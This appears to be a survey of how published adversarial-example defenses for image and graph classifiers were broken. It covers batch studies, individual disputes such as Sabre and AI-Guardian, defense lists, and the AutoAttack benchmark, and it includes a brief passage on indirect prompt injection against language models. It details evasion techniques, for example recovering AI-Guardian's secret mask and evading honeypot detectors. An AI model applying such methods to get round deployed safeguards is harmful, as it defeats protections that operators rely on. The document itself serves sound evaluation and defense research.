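The five defenses with smaller losses all used networks that were already robust, so it is more informative to compare each defense with its underlying network. Croce and colleagues did this by attacking those networks without the extra computation.

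In four of the five cases, the network was more accurate under attack without the defense. One network scored 53.9% without it and 52.2% with it, and another scored 49.3% without and 43.8% with. The fifth defense made no difference, with accuracy at 66.6% either way. All five defenses would look fairly robust in a list of accuracies under attack, but any robustness they had came from the underlying networks.

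One of the four large failures may still offer real protection. This defense adds random noise to the picture and then removes it with a trained network, which takes 176 times as much computation as the classifier alone. Its accuracy under attack was 33.7%, less than half the claimed figure, but the classifier alone scored 0%. The defense would still add one to a count of false claims, just as a defense that does nothing would.

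The fifth of the smaller failures is a defense that alters each picture to make the network more confident in the label it has already chosen. This almost never changes the label, so the defense could never have corrected mistakes as intended. It does make many attacks fail by flattening the signal they follow, but an attack that used only the final labels cut accuracy from the reported 79.2% to 66.6%.

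Part of the overestimation came from a default setting in the attack software, AutoAttack, which returns the original picture if it can't find an adversarial example. Some designers had run AutoAttack on the underlying network, then tested the full defense on the resulting pictures. The underlying network was already robust, so most of those pictures were unaltered. One defense had 60.9% accuracy in this test. Its accuracy fell to 52.2% when Croce and colleagues kept the altered pictures even if they had not fooled the underlying network.

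Some of the reconstructions were inexact. One of the nine defenses had no public code, so Croce and colleagues wrote their own version. For another, they processed images in batches of 50 instead of 512 to save memory, which they acknowledge may have weakened the defense. Both were among the five defenses with smaller losses, where a difference of a few points matters most.

### Graphs and language models

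Graph neural networks label linked items, such as scientific papers connected by citations, using each item's own features and those of its neighbours. An attacker can add or delete links, up to a limit called the perturbation budget.

In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023), Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues sorted 49 defenses from major conferences and journals by technique. They then tested seven, about one per category and "usually the most highly cited", favouring those with public code. They chose the seven before running any experiments and reported on all of them.

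This makes theirs the only one of the four studies with a stated group that the tested defenses came from. The seven make up 14% of the 49. However, the attackers left out two whole categories, the ten defenses based on robust training (which includes adversarial training) and the three miscellaneous ones. The sample therefore represents at most the other 36 defenses, and it covers 19% of them.

All seven defenses were less robust than their designers had reported. Mujkanovic and colleagues plotted accuracy against the number of changed links and used the area under the curve as a score, so that the result would not depend on a single limit on changes. Attacks tailored to each defense lowered this score by 40% on average compared with attacks designed for an undefended network.

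That 40% compares two kinds of attack that they ran themselves, so it is not the average gap from the figures in the original papers. They also adjusted each defense's settings to make it more robust, and their untailored attacks on the whole graph were probably stronger than those in most of the original papers.

Almost half of the seven defenses did worse than an undefended network, and most of the others did about the same. SVD-GCN, which simplifies the pattern of links to try to remove suspicious ones, failed worst. On the Cora ML dataset, changing 2% of the links cut its accuracy to below 24%. Two defenses, GRAND and one based on a "soft" version of the median, kept some of their advantage in some settings, though less than their designers had reported. GRAND did better on one of the two main datasets than on the other, so testing it on only one could have led to either conclusion.

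Several of these defenses relied on traits of existing attacks that a new attack could avoid. One, for example, deleted links between items with dissimilar features, because existing attacks tended to add such links. An attacker who knows this can link only items similar enough to pass. The first working attack on that defense took about half an hour, and the one on SVD-GCN took three days. *GPromptShield* (2026), which proposes a newer graph defense, also says earlier defenses are less robust than their papers reported because they relied on such traits.

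Some defenses for language models are meant to stop indirect prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions in material, such as an email or a web page, that a model will read while doing a task. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which concerns Google's Gemini models, many academic evaluations of these defenses have used attacks that do not adapt to the defense. Mujkanovic and colleagues found the same weakness in the graph literature before they ran their tests. This is a reason to distrust the reported success rates, but it doesn't show how many of the defenses would fail.

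### From chosen targets to a failure rate

A successful attack shows that a defense is broken, however the attackers chose their target. The four studies also show that such failures were common among defenses that looked convincing. They occurred even in defenses that had passed peer review at a leading conference, had been tested with adaptive attacks by their designers, or were widely cited. More than one group of attackers found these failures. Carlini worked on both the ten detectors and the thirteen conference defenses, but the studies of test-time and graph defenses had entirely different authors.

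The break rate among chosen targets can differ from the share of all defenses that would fail. Suppose 60 of a field's 100 published defenses are flawed. Attackers looking for instructive mistakes might choose 13 of the flawed ones and break them all. They would report 13 of 13, although the field's true failure rate was 60%.

This can happen even if they report all their results honestly. Tramèr and colleagues guarded against leaving out defenses they had failed to break once the experiments were done, but their goal was to teach readers how to attack defenses, and a defense with an obvious flaw suited that better.

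When a study tests one defense per idea, its failure rate also describes ideas more than papers. Suppose ten papers use the same flawed idea and one paper uses a sound one. Testing one defense of each kind gives a failure rate of 50%, but the rate among the papers is 10 of 11, or 91%, so the selection rule makes this literature look better than it is. The thirteen-defense study and the graph study both used a version of this rule.

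Leaving out adversarial training raises the share of defenses broken. Mujkanovic and colleagues excluded robust training from their sample and noted that Tramèr and colleagues had done the same. Without its two forms of adversarial training, the ICLR 2018 result would have been 7 of 7 instead of 7 of 9. Much of the difference between that conference's 78% and the 100% in later studies could therefore come from the choice of targets rather than a change in the quality of new defenses.

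Of the four sets, the ten detectors come closest to a complete group, because they were selected by a date rule. The attackers sampled the graph defenses from a known list, based on citations and available code. The attackers relied more on their own judgement to choose the thirteen conference defenses and the nine test-time defenses, and a failure rate from either set applies only to the defenses in it.

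| Study | How the attackers chose | Tested | What counted as failure | Result | Typical change under the new attacks | Held in part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | The first seven papers on detection | 10 detectors | The attacker evades the detector | 10 evaded; 5 had added no robustness | Average distance needed on MNIST: 2.05 undefended, 2.26 to 3.81 with a detector | The detector that switches off random parts of the network |
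| Tramèr and colleagues | Accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, and illustrates a concept | 13 | Accuracy falls substantially below the claim | 13 fell short; 10 lost nearly all protection | 50% to 0.16%; 57% to under 5% | Mixup Inference, ME-Net, asymmetrical adversarial training |
| Croce and colleagues | A "representative variety" of recent test-time defenses | 9 | Accuracy below the reported figure; falls of more than half noted separately | 9 fell short; 4 by more than half | 65.1% to 12.6%; 57.8% to 52.2% | Five kept 44% to 67%, but no more than their underlying networks; one kept 33.7%, up from 0% |
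| Mujkanovic and colleagues | About one per category from a list of 49, usually the most cited | 7 graph defenses | Less robust than reported | 7 fell short; almost half did worse than no defense | Robustness score down 40% on average | GRAND and the soft-median defense, in some settings |

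## Attacks on a single defense and what happens to the record

A paper that tests many defenses at once is easy to find and cite. An attack on a single defense may appear only in a short preprint, a blog post or a comment on a review site, where readers of the original paper may never see it. The designers may also change the defense in response, making it less clear which version the attack broke.

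### Three releases of Sabre

*Sabre* (Diallo and Patras, 2024) proposed a defense that filters and reconstructs each picture before classifying it. The paper was presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference, and claimed over 60% accuracy on MNIST at a max-norm budget of 0.5. That is impossible, because at that budget an attacker can turn every digit into the same grey square, which limits any classifier to 10%.

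Another suspicious result was that the defense scored 94% under attack but only 83% on unaltered pictures. Diallo and Patras said that the defense raises accuracy by removing noise from its inputs. Carlini replied that leaving every picture unchanged would then be a stronger attack than the ones they had used. So even if their explanation is right, those attacks were too weak to test the defense.

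*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) traced the cause to a bug in the test code. The code applied BPDA, which is meant for steps without a usable gradient, to a step that already had one, so the attack followed a poor substitute for the real gradient. Carlini changed the one line responsible, and accuracy fell to 0%.

Diallo and Patras answered that their first code release had been incomplete, and they published a new version. Carlini accepted that research code can contain bugs, especially after cleanup for release. But the new version also rounded pixel values, a step the paper did not describe. Diallo and Patras said they had left out such details because they were not fundamental to the method and a conference paper has limited space. Carlini objected that if the defense fails without this step, the paper should have described it.

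The new version's test code had the opposite bug. It did not apply BPDA to the rounding step, which needed it because rounding has no usable gradient. Another one-line change lowered robust accuracy below the baseline's.

The designers then said this fix was incomplete too and needed adjusting for CIFAR-10. Carlini emailed them six times over six weeks to ask for the code or a description, and asked the conference's program chairs for help. He got neither, and published his attack on 6 May 2024, about two weeks before the conference. Later that month the designers sent him code with far more extensive changes, which the paper also didn't document. He disabled one line during the attack, and accuracy fell to 0% again.

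This account of the correspondence is Carlini's, and the designers might describe it differently. The attacks are easier to check because he printed the first two line changes in full.

The computer science bibliography dblp lists Diallo and Patras' paper with no correction or withdrawal. The publisher's site may carry a notice that dblp lacks, but someone who found the paper through dblp would see no sign there that anyone had broken the defense.

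### A break that the designers accepted

AI-Guardian, which appeared at S&P a year earlier, relies on a secret. Its designers trained a classifier f to label ordinary pictures correctly, but to give a particular wrong label when a secret pattern covers some of the pixels. The defended system stamps the pattern on every picture it receives, runs f, and translates the wrong label back into the right one. For a picture x, its answer is

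P⁻¹(f(M·x + (1 − M)·Z)),

where the mask M is 0 at the stamped pixels and 1 elsewhere, Z is the pattern, and P is the rule that swaps each label for another. The designers assumed an attacker who knows f but not M, Z or P, and who can send pictures to the defended system and see its class scores.

Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, recovered all three secrets within those limits:

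1. To find the mask, he changed one pixel at a time. If the scores stayed the same, the pattern covered that pixel. An MNIST picture has 784 pixels, so this takes 785 queries.
2. To find the label swaps, he ran a short attack on f for every pair of classes. Training had made it unusually easy to push a picture from its true class to its secret counterpart.
3. To find the pattern, he adjusted a guess until f gave the same scores on pictures stamped with the guess as the defended system gave on the originals.

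Each step worked perfectly on all 100 models that Carlini trained to test it. On the designers' own MNIST models, with a budget of 0.25, the full attack forced a chosen wrong label on 92% of pictures and reduced accuracy to 0%. Carlini also says that robustness fell from a claimed 98% to 8%. The 8% is apparently the share of pictures that did not get the chosen label, so a list of broken defenses could record either 8% or 0% for the same attack.

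AI-Guardian's designers gave Carlini their code, commented on drafts of his paper and acknowledged that his attack fools their defense. This is unusually clear confirmation of a break, but it appears in the attack paper, so someone who reads only the AI-Guardian paper would not see it.

Carlini picked this defense because a top security conference had accepted it and because it was "obviously insecure". For example, its designers had reported that attacks with a budget of 2.0 succeeded less than 30% of the time, although a budget of 1.0 is enough to replace any picture with any other. Because Carlini chose the defense partly for its obvious weakness, its failure is poor evidence about a typical defense.

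### A defense that changed before publication

In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019) tried to trap attackers. They trained the network to misclassify any picture that carries a certain added pattern, which creates an easy route to a wrong label. Attack software tends to find this route, and the resulting adversarial examples produce internal responses similar to those for the planted pattern. A detector compares each picture's response with the planted pattern's and rejects close matches.

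The detector's AUC is the chance that it rates a random adversarial example as more suspicious than a random ordinary picture. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. The reported AUC was at least 0.97 against earlier attacks and 0.76 against the strongest adaptive attack, which had a perturbation budget 6.3 times larger.

The designers gave Carlini early access to their code. In *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (Carlini, 2020), he first tried to get a wrong label and avoid the signature at the same time, using a weighted sum of the two goals. This cut the AUC to 0.46. The designers had already tried the same formula, and he could not explain why it had failed for them. He then alternated between the goals. If the picture already had a wrong label, he used the next step only to evade the detector. Otherwise he used it to change the label, in a direction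 chosen not to make the picture easier to detect. The AUC fell to 0.02, meaning the detector almost always scored the ordinary picture as more suspicious than the adversarial one.

Keeping the signature secret did not help, because an attacker can estimate it by making many adversarial examples and averaging the network's responses to them. This works because the trap is designed to make those responses alike.

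Shan and colleagues added randomness and more layers to the detector before presenting it at the 2020 Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS). Carlini did not test the amended version, so he called his result a partial break and left open whether a stronger attack would succeed.

A later attack at least partly answered that question. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, attacked a version that ignores a random sample of the network's units when it compares responses. They had converted the designers' model to different software, which could have introduced errors, so they sent their adversarial examples to the designers, who confirmed that the examples evaded detection.

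Someone who looks up the defense today may find neither attack. The designers last revised the preprint on 28 September 2020, so it can't mention the 2021 attack. The instructions in Shan and colleagues' code repository include the randomized comparison as an option, but don't mention that attacks have broken the defense both with and without it.

### An attack paper with a bug

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) gave a network noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions and combined predictions from several of its inner layers. Their rule for combining them, CrossMax, adjusts each layer's scores to a common scale, then takes a high-ranking score for each class (the third-highest in the released code) instead of the average. They claimed 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, without adversarial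 training.

In November 2024 Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr reported that they had cut the defense's accuracy to nearly zero. But their attack exceeded the 8/255 limit on changes to a picture. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, explains that the attack ran in up to 20 rounds and applied the limit to each round separately. Each round started from the previous round's altered picture, so the changes could add up to 160/255. When Fort ran the code, the largest change had reached about 31/255 after four rounds.

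Zhang and Tramèr acknowledged the mistake within days. Fort then ran his own attack within the proper limit on a larger version of the defense and reported a preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100.

The corrected paper includes three more researchers, Schlarmann, Croce and Hein, who had separately questioned the defense's evaluation in a public comment on the review site OpenReview. It opens with a notice about the error. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, first measured 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, using the designers' released code. Their attack then lowered this in stages:

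| Attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| The same, but built on a copy that averages predictions instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% |
| The same, averaging the gradient over the defense's randomness | 27.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more averaging and a different measure of error | 11.3% |
| Best result for each picture from this and a second attack | 10.9% |

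On CIFAR-100 the figure fell from 47.9% to a final 13.6%. Both results come from 100 test images, so they are less precise than results on a full test set, but the falls are far too large to be sampling error.

The original claim still fails under the corrected attack, but the defense no longer counts as broken under a rule that requires accuracy near zero. Fort considers the remaining robustness "non-trivial". His larger model is not directly comparable with the one Zhang and colleagues attacked, but a result a little above 20% would also be far below the 48% claimed for CIFAR-100.

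Fort also questions whether every successful attack should count. He showed a lecture audience two altered pictures and a short list of possible labels. Most people agreed with the model that a house was a road and that the sea was a mountain. If a change alters what a person sees, the model's new label is arguably not a mistake. But two pictures can't show how often this happens, and a short list of labels makes agreement more likely. Zhang and colleagues found that some of their successful changes had a recognizable meaning, while others did not seem to have one.

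They now recommend saving the adversarial examples to disk and checking them with a separate program that measures the size of the changes and runs the original defense. This would have caught their own error. As with stochastic activation pruning, the defense did fall well short of its claim, but the first published evidence of that was wrong.

### One break or several

Sabre could count as one broken defense, because there is one paper, or as at least three, because a different attack broke each release of the code. Only the first attack tested the code that accompanied the paper. The later releases contained components that the paper did not describe.

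The honeypot defense is harder to classify. Carlini broke a version that the designers replaced before the conference, so anyone who listed the conference paper as broken in late 2020 would have been counting a version he had not tested. The 2021 attack makes that entry easier to justify, but the 2020 attack alone is still the wrong evidence for it.

Counting versions also distorts a failure rate. Suppose outsiders test ten defenses and five fail. Their designers release two revisions of each failed defense, and all of the revisions fail too. The five defenses that held have only one version each because their designers had no reason to revise them. The failure rate is then 50% by paper (5 of 10) and 75% by version (15 of 20), although both counts cover the same ten ideas.

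Counting each defense paper once avoids this if the entry records which version the attackers tested. If the designers later release a revision that nobody attacks, the original claim stays refuted and the revision is untested. Counting attack papers would be worse, since the two reports and the OpenReview comment on "Ensemble everything everywhere" all concern one defense.

### Why single breaks often go unpublished

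Carlini recorded his screen while he broke the honeypot defense, which took two and a half hours from when he first read the code. He says that this is not unusual. He also says that researchers learn little from a break that amounts to running gradient descent properly, beyond the fact that one idea does not work. Such a break leaves little to publish, which helps explain the remark in the *AutoAdvExBench* paper that academics rarely see one break as a research contribution.

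Some attacks on a single defense are published because the paper also contributes something else. Carlini's attack on AI-Guardian was also an experiment in using a language model as a research assistant. GPT-4 wrote all of the attack code on his instructions, although he thought he could have written it faster himself. Bryniarski and colleagues introduced a general attack method and tested it on several detectors. An equally sound attack on one defense that used no new method would be harder to publish.

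Publishing an attack can also bring disputes and extra work. Breaking Sabre required changing one line of code, but the correspondence about it went on for weeks. Carlini writes that several people he respects tried to talk him out of criticizing the paper publicly.

He thinks that hundreds of people, perhaps thousands, could break such defenses, and he was surprised that dozens were not competing to do so. In May 2024 he offered to buy dinner for anyone who broke a newly accepted defense before he posted his own attack. The offer covers the security conferences S&P, CCS, USENIX Security and NDSS. He left out machine-learning conferences because they accept too many defenses.

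A dinner is a small reward, and the offer does not help at the conferences where most of the claims appear. Three of the four defenses described here came from security conferences, and Carlini co-wrote an attack paper on each of them. A break of a single defense is therefore most likely to be recorded if he or someone close to him happens to examine that defense.

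## Community lists and totals repeated in surveys

A public list showing each defense next to the attempts to break it would make readers less likely to miss the attacks on Sabre or AI-Guardian. Volunteers built such a list, RobustML, for defenses against white-box attackers. Each row gives the defense's name and venue, the dataset, the threat model, the clean accuracy, the claimed robustness and any outside analyses. For example, the row for thermometer encoding lists ICLR 2018, CIFAR-10, a max-norm budget of 8/255, clean accuracy of 90% and claimed robustness of 79%.

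### How a defense gets onto the list

A defense qualifies for the main list if its designers have published it, claim robustness against white-box attackers and have released their code. An analysis must come from a third party and also have public code. A companion list from RobustML covers defenses that researchers have proposed but not formally published.

The page for RobustML's *Adversarial Example Defenses* on the code-sharing site GitHub describes a catalog of defenses "paired with attacks that break them (where applicable)". Anyone can suggest an entry there by opening an issue (a public request) or submitting a pull request (a proposed edit). The list itself uses the broader term "analyses", which could include the failed attacks that are also needed to calculate a failure rate.

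Public code makes errors easier to find, as it did for stochastic activation pruning, but requiring it keeps many defenses off the list. Seven of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner broke in 2017 had no public code, so at most three could have qualified.

RobustML also offers a software package meant to make claims specific and testable. Designers wrap their model in a standard format and state its threat model in code. Attackers wrap their attack in a matching format, and a shared function runs the attack against the model. If researchers used the package widely, attackers would have less need to rebuild defenses from scratch.

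### Fourteen papers in 17 rows

In December 2025 the main list had 17 rows from 14 papers. Two papers on certified defenses took up five rows between them because they made claims on several datasets.

Published attacks have broken at least eight of the 14. The whole-conference tests of ICLR and CVPR 2018 broke seven, and Carlini and Wagner had earlier broken the eighth, defensive distillation. Defensive distillation is the oldest entry, from 2016, and its designers claimed that attacks succeeded only 0.45% of the time.

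| Status | Papers | Rows | Defenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken | 8 | 8 | Defensive distillation, pixel deflection, HGD, random resizing, thermometer encoding, input transformations, stochastic activation pruning, PixelDefend |
| Kept its claimed accuracy in the ICLR test | 1 | 1 | Adversarial training |
| Certified | 3 | 6 | Wong and Kolter; Croce and colleagues; Andriushchenko and Hein |
| Not covered by the conference tests or the four studies with chosen targets | 2 | 2 | Schott and colleagues; Sinha and colleagues |

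The share broken is 57% counted by paper (8 of 14) and 47% counted by row (8 of 17). The two figures differ only because of the extra rows for certified defenses.

Attackers have little room to lower the accuracy of those certified entries. One method by Croce and colleagues, for example, has an accuracy under attack of 96.42% on MNIST and a proven minimum of 96.37%. If the proof and the code are correct, no attack within the stated budget can lower that figure by more than 0.05 points. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, the gap is wider but still only 4.1 points (73.4% against 69.3%).

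The 57% is also a poor guide to defenses in general, because the list draws heavily on one conference. It includes six of the nine ICLR 2018 defenses that Athalye and colleagues tested, and these account for five of the eight breaks. It includes none of the 39 defenses in the four studies whose attackers chose their targets.

The claims are also not directly comparable, because the one for defensive distillation is an attacker's success rate, while the others are accuracies. The accuracies for random resizing and pixel deflection cover only pictures that the undefended model labelled correctly, so they look higher than they would over all pictures.

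The companion list has five rows from four papers. Two of the claims would be unimpressive even if they were true:

- James Gannon's method claims 78.2% accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.1. Wong and Kolter's certified defense has the same clean accuracy, 98.2%, and a claim of 94.2% at the same budget.
- A method by Mustafa and colleagues claims 32.32% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where ordinary adversarial training claims 46%. Its clean accuracy is a few points higher, at about 91% against 87%.

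Lin and colleagues report that their defense keeps 76.06% accuracy on ImageNet under attack at 8/255, barely below its clean accuracy of 77.32%. This claim also looks too good. HGD looked just as strong until attackers who knew how it worked tested it, which is a good reason to test the newer claim, though not proof that it is false.

### No up-to-date list of broken defenses

As of December 2025, the newest defense on the main list was from NeurIPS 2019, about six years earlier. It is unclear why additions stopped, but it wasn't for lack of eligible defenses. Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defenses in 2020, all with code that was public or shared on request, and none of them is on the list.

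The work involved may be part of the explanation. Croce and colleagues, who launched RobustBench in 2020, describe RobustML as focused on adaptive evaluations, which take more work than running the same attacks on every model. RobustBench also accepts adaptive evaluations from outsiders, especially where its standard attacks seem to overestimate robustness. It therefore serves part of RobustML's purpose, but it ranks models and does not catalog refuted papers.

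As of October 2026, there seems to be no up-to-date public list of broken defenses. A list that Waseda University updated on 1 September 2026 collects papers about adversarial examples in general and does not track which defenses have failed.

### Two different totals of "over thirty"

Without such a list, people tend to rely on totals from researchers who break defenses. Two of these totals sound alike but cover different defenses.

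In 2024 Carlini wrote that he had broken over 30 published defenses and about a dozen unpublished ones. He linked to eleven of his papers but did not list the defenses. The attack papers he had co-written by then support the published count, since they cover 36 defenses, namely the ten detectors, seven defenses from ICLR 2018, two from CVPR 2018, the thirteen from 2020, defensive distillation, the honeypot defense, AI-Guardian and Sabre. The roughly dozen unpublished defenses are harder to check, because there may be no public paper on either the defense or the attack.

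The other total comes from a footnote in the *AutoAdvExBench* paper, where Carlini and colleagues write that later analysis has shown "over thirty peer-reviewed and published" defenses to be ineffective. They cite five attack papers, which together cover 34 defenses: the ten detectors, the thirteen conference defenses, nine test-time defenses, the honeypot defense and AI-Guardian.

The 34 and the 35 have only 25 defenses in common, so together they cover 44 different defenses. Carlini took no part in the study of nine test-time defenses, so those count only toward the footnote's total. The footnote leaves out Sabre and the nine defenses from ICLR and CVPR 2018.

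The description "peer-reviewed and published" doesn't fit all 34 defenses. Two of the test-time defenses were preprints when Croce and colleagues attacked them, and Carlini and Wagner chose detection papers by release date, whether or not the papers had passed peer review. The ten detectors also came from only seven papers, so the footnote's total falls to 31 if we count papers, or 29 if we also exclude the two preprints.

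The total also depends on how badly a defense must fail to count as broken. A stricter count would include only 21 defenses: the five detectors that added no robustness, the ten conference defenses that lost nearly all their protection, the four test-time defenses that lost more than half their robust accuracy, the honeypot defense, and AI-Guardian.

The *AutoAdvExBench* paper also reports automated attacks, but these shouldn't count toward either total. Its best AI agent succeeded against 21% of the real-world implementations in the benchmark. Carlini and colleagues warn against treating any of these successes as a definitive break, because they may have simplified some defenses or run them with poor settings. Earlier attack papers had also broken some of these defenses, so adding the agent's successes could count those defenses twice.

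### A total without duplicates

A fuller total can include both sets, along with the seven graph defenses and "Ensemble everything everywhere". The count below uses these rules:

1. Each defense counts once, however many attacks or revised versions there are.
2. It counts if a published attack left it less robust than its designers had reported, even if some protection remained.
3. Corrections and repeat attacks do not add to the total.
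4. Results from automated benchmarks and leaderboards do not count.

| Defenses | In the *AutoAdvExBench* footnote | Carlini took part in an attack | Defense papers | Defenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectors attacked in 2017 | Yes | Yes | 7 | 10 |
| ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS defenses attacked in 2020 | Yes | Yes | 13 | 13 |
| Test-time defenses | Yes | No | 9 | 9 |
| Honeypot defense and AI-Guardian | Yes | Yes | 2 | 2 |
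| ICLR 2018 defenses with obfuscated gradients | No | Yes | 7 | 7 |
| CVPR 2018 white-box defenses | No | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| Sabre and "Ensemble everything everywhere" | No | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| Graph defenses | No | No | 7 | 7 |
| **Total** | | | **49** | **52** |

No defense belongs to two of these groups, but Defense-GAN, stochastic activation pruning, the honeypot defense and "Ensemble everything everywhere" each faced at least two published attacks, and Sabre had three releases. Counting every attack or release separately would raise the total to at least 58 without adding any defenses.

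Six of the 52 are borderline, and removing them leaves 46. Four of the test-time defenses lost less than 10 percentage points, which may not be enough to call them broken. The other two, HGD and the LID detector, are borderline because it is debatable what their designers claimed.

On the other hand, the total leaves out some real breaks, such as that of defensive distillation, as well as other detectors that Bryniarski and colleagues attacked in 2021 and the unpublished defenses that Carlini mentions. So 52 is the number of defenses in a particular set of attack papers, and attackers have almost certainly broken more.

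Carlini helped attack 36 of the 52, or 69%. Those breaks are still real, and many of the designers confirmed them. But if he had worked on something else, the total might be much smaller without the defenses being any better. The total is therefore weak evidence of how the quality of defenses has changed over time.

### How the ICLR 2018 figures changed

Athalye and colleagues reported breaking six of the nine ICLR 2018 defenses completely and one partially, but later papers have stated this result differently.

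The *AutoAdvExBench* paper reports that the ICLR study broke eight defenses. The correct number is seven, or six if a partial break does not count. An early version of the study reported breaking seven of eight, so the eight may be the number of defenses tested in that version. Carlini co-wrote both papers, which suggests that even people who know the original work well can misremember its figures.

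*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* is more accurate. It correctly says that seven of nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients, but it also says that Athalye and colleagues circumvented all seven, when they circumvented one of them, Defense-GAN, only partially. Jalal and colleagues finished breaking Defense-GAN in 2019, so all seven have now been broken.

The same paper describes the nine as defenses "accepted at ICLR 2018", without mentioning that the study excluded certified and black-box defenses. A reader could conclude that 78% of the conference's defenses failed. Athalye and colleagues counted 13 defense papers in their talk, and 54% of those are known to have failed.

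The *AutoAdvExBench* footnote also omits that Carlini called his 2020 attack on the honeypot defense a partial break, though it cites the attack as evidence that a published defense was ineffective. It does not cite the stronger evidence from 2021.

These changes all make the defenses look somewhat worse than the cited attacks showed. But leaving ICLR 2018 out of the footnote has the opposite effect, because it removes seven broken defenses from the total. None of the mistakes changes the broad picture, though they could affect a failure rate calculated from the figures.

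A copied claim can also differ from the original. RobustML lists HGD as a white-box defense but omits its designers' caveat about oblivious attacks, so anyone relying on the list would count the claim as simply false.

### What surveys count

No survey seems to have calculated its own failure rate for defenses by checking each one's claim against later attacks. Reviews of the literature usually repeat the results of a few batch tests. A typical summary, in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, describes a persistent cycle in which researchers propose defenses and adaptive attacks break them, citing the ten detectors, the seven ICLR defenses and the thirteen defenses from 2020. The summary is sound for those 30 defenses, but all of them were at least six years old when the paper appeared in 2026.

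It also says that the thirteen defenses were broken by "similar adaptive strategies". The basic techniques were similar, but Tramèr and colleagues stressed that no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen and that each attack had to fit its target. Without this caveat, a reader might think a fixed set of attacks is enough to test any defense.

Counting defense papers that include an adaptive attack is easier than counting defenses that fail, but it can mislead. By Carlini's count, ten of the thirteen papers included one, and Tramèr and colleagues later broke those ten defenses. Anyone surveying the papers only for the presence of an adaptive attack would have passed all ten.

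## Leaderboards that re-test every entry with the same attacks

RobustML needed volunteers to design an attack for each new entry. A leaderboard can instead run one fixed program on every model, which is quicker and makes the results comparable. Two early attempts had problems, according to Croce and colleagues, the team behind RobustBench. DEEPSEC averaged a defense's results over several attacks. If a defense resists four attacks completely and fails completely against a fifth, its average is 80%, but a real attacker would use the fifth. Another leaderboard relied on RayS, an attack that uses only a model's final labels. Its robustness figures tended to be too high, even compared with those reported by the defenses' designers.

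### Four attacks and one verdict per picture

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, has no settings to adjust. It combines four attacks:

1. A version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps twice as large as the perturbation budget and runs for 100 steps, trying to raise the cross-entropy, the usual measure of a classifier's error.
2. The same search with a different measure of error, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). It aims at one wrong label at a time and tries the nine that the model scores highest.
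3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. It succeeds if that change fits inside the budget.
4. Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It tries random changes to square patches of the picture and keeps the ones that help, with up to 5,000 queries to the model.

The second attack avoids a weakness of the first, whose gradient can round to zero if all the class scores are multiplied by a large constant. In its simplest form, the DLR for a picture with true label y is

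DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong score) / (z₁ − z₃),

where z_y is the score of the true class, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest of all the scores. Suppose a model gives a picture of a cat the scores 9 for cat, 6 for dog and 3 for truck. The DLR is −(9 − 6)/(9 − 3) = −0.5. If someone multiplies every score by 1,000, it is still −0.5, so the attack can work as before. The value becomes positive once a wrong class has the highest score.

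AutoAttack counts a picture as correctly labelled only if it survives all four attacks. RobustBench runs them in order and gives each attack only the pictures that the earlier ones failed on. The combined figure can therefore be lower than the best single attack achieves. These are results from Croce and Hein's study for five defenses on CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255 or very close to it:

| Defense | Claimed | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
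|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 58.6% | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% |
| A replacement for the cross-entropy loss in training | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Jacobian regularization, which trains the model's gradients to look like pictures | 15.5% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
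| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

The first attack alone would have left the third defense with 89.48% accuracy, far more than its designers claimed, although its true accuracy is zero. FAB left the accuracy of k-winners-take-all unchanged at 79.28%. Across the study's 49 deterministic models, the DLR attack was the most reliable of the four. It was never more than 12 points worse than the best attack on a model, while each of the others was at least 59 points worse on some model.

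### What AutoAttack found in 2020

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 defenses, most of which had appeared at leading machine-learning and computer vision conferences. They used the original trained models if these were public or available on request, and otherwise retrained the models with the designers' code. Some defenses are missing because their designers did not reply or could supply neither models nor code. Croce and Hein describe the study as "by no means an exhaustive survey".

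Unlike most of the batch tests, the study does not describe choosing defenses by how likely they were to fail. It also includes many variants of adversarial training, which the attackers of the graph defenses and the thirteen conference defenses left out. But it still selected defenses by availability, and at least two of the models came from papers that ICLR had rejected.

According to the abstract, robust accuracy was lower than published "in all except one of the cases". The detailed results match this. They cover 49 models without randomness and six with it, three of which were tested at two budgets, for a total of 58 results.

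| Fall below the published figure | Models without randomness | Models with randomness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fall | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Up to 5 points | 27 | 0 | 27 |
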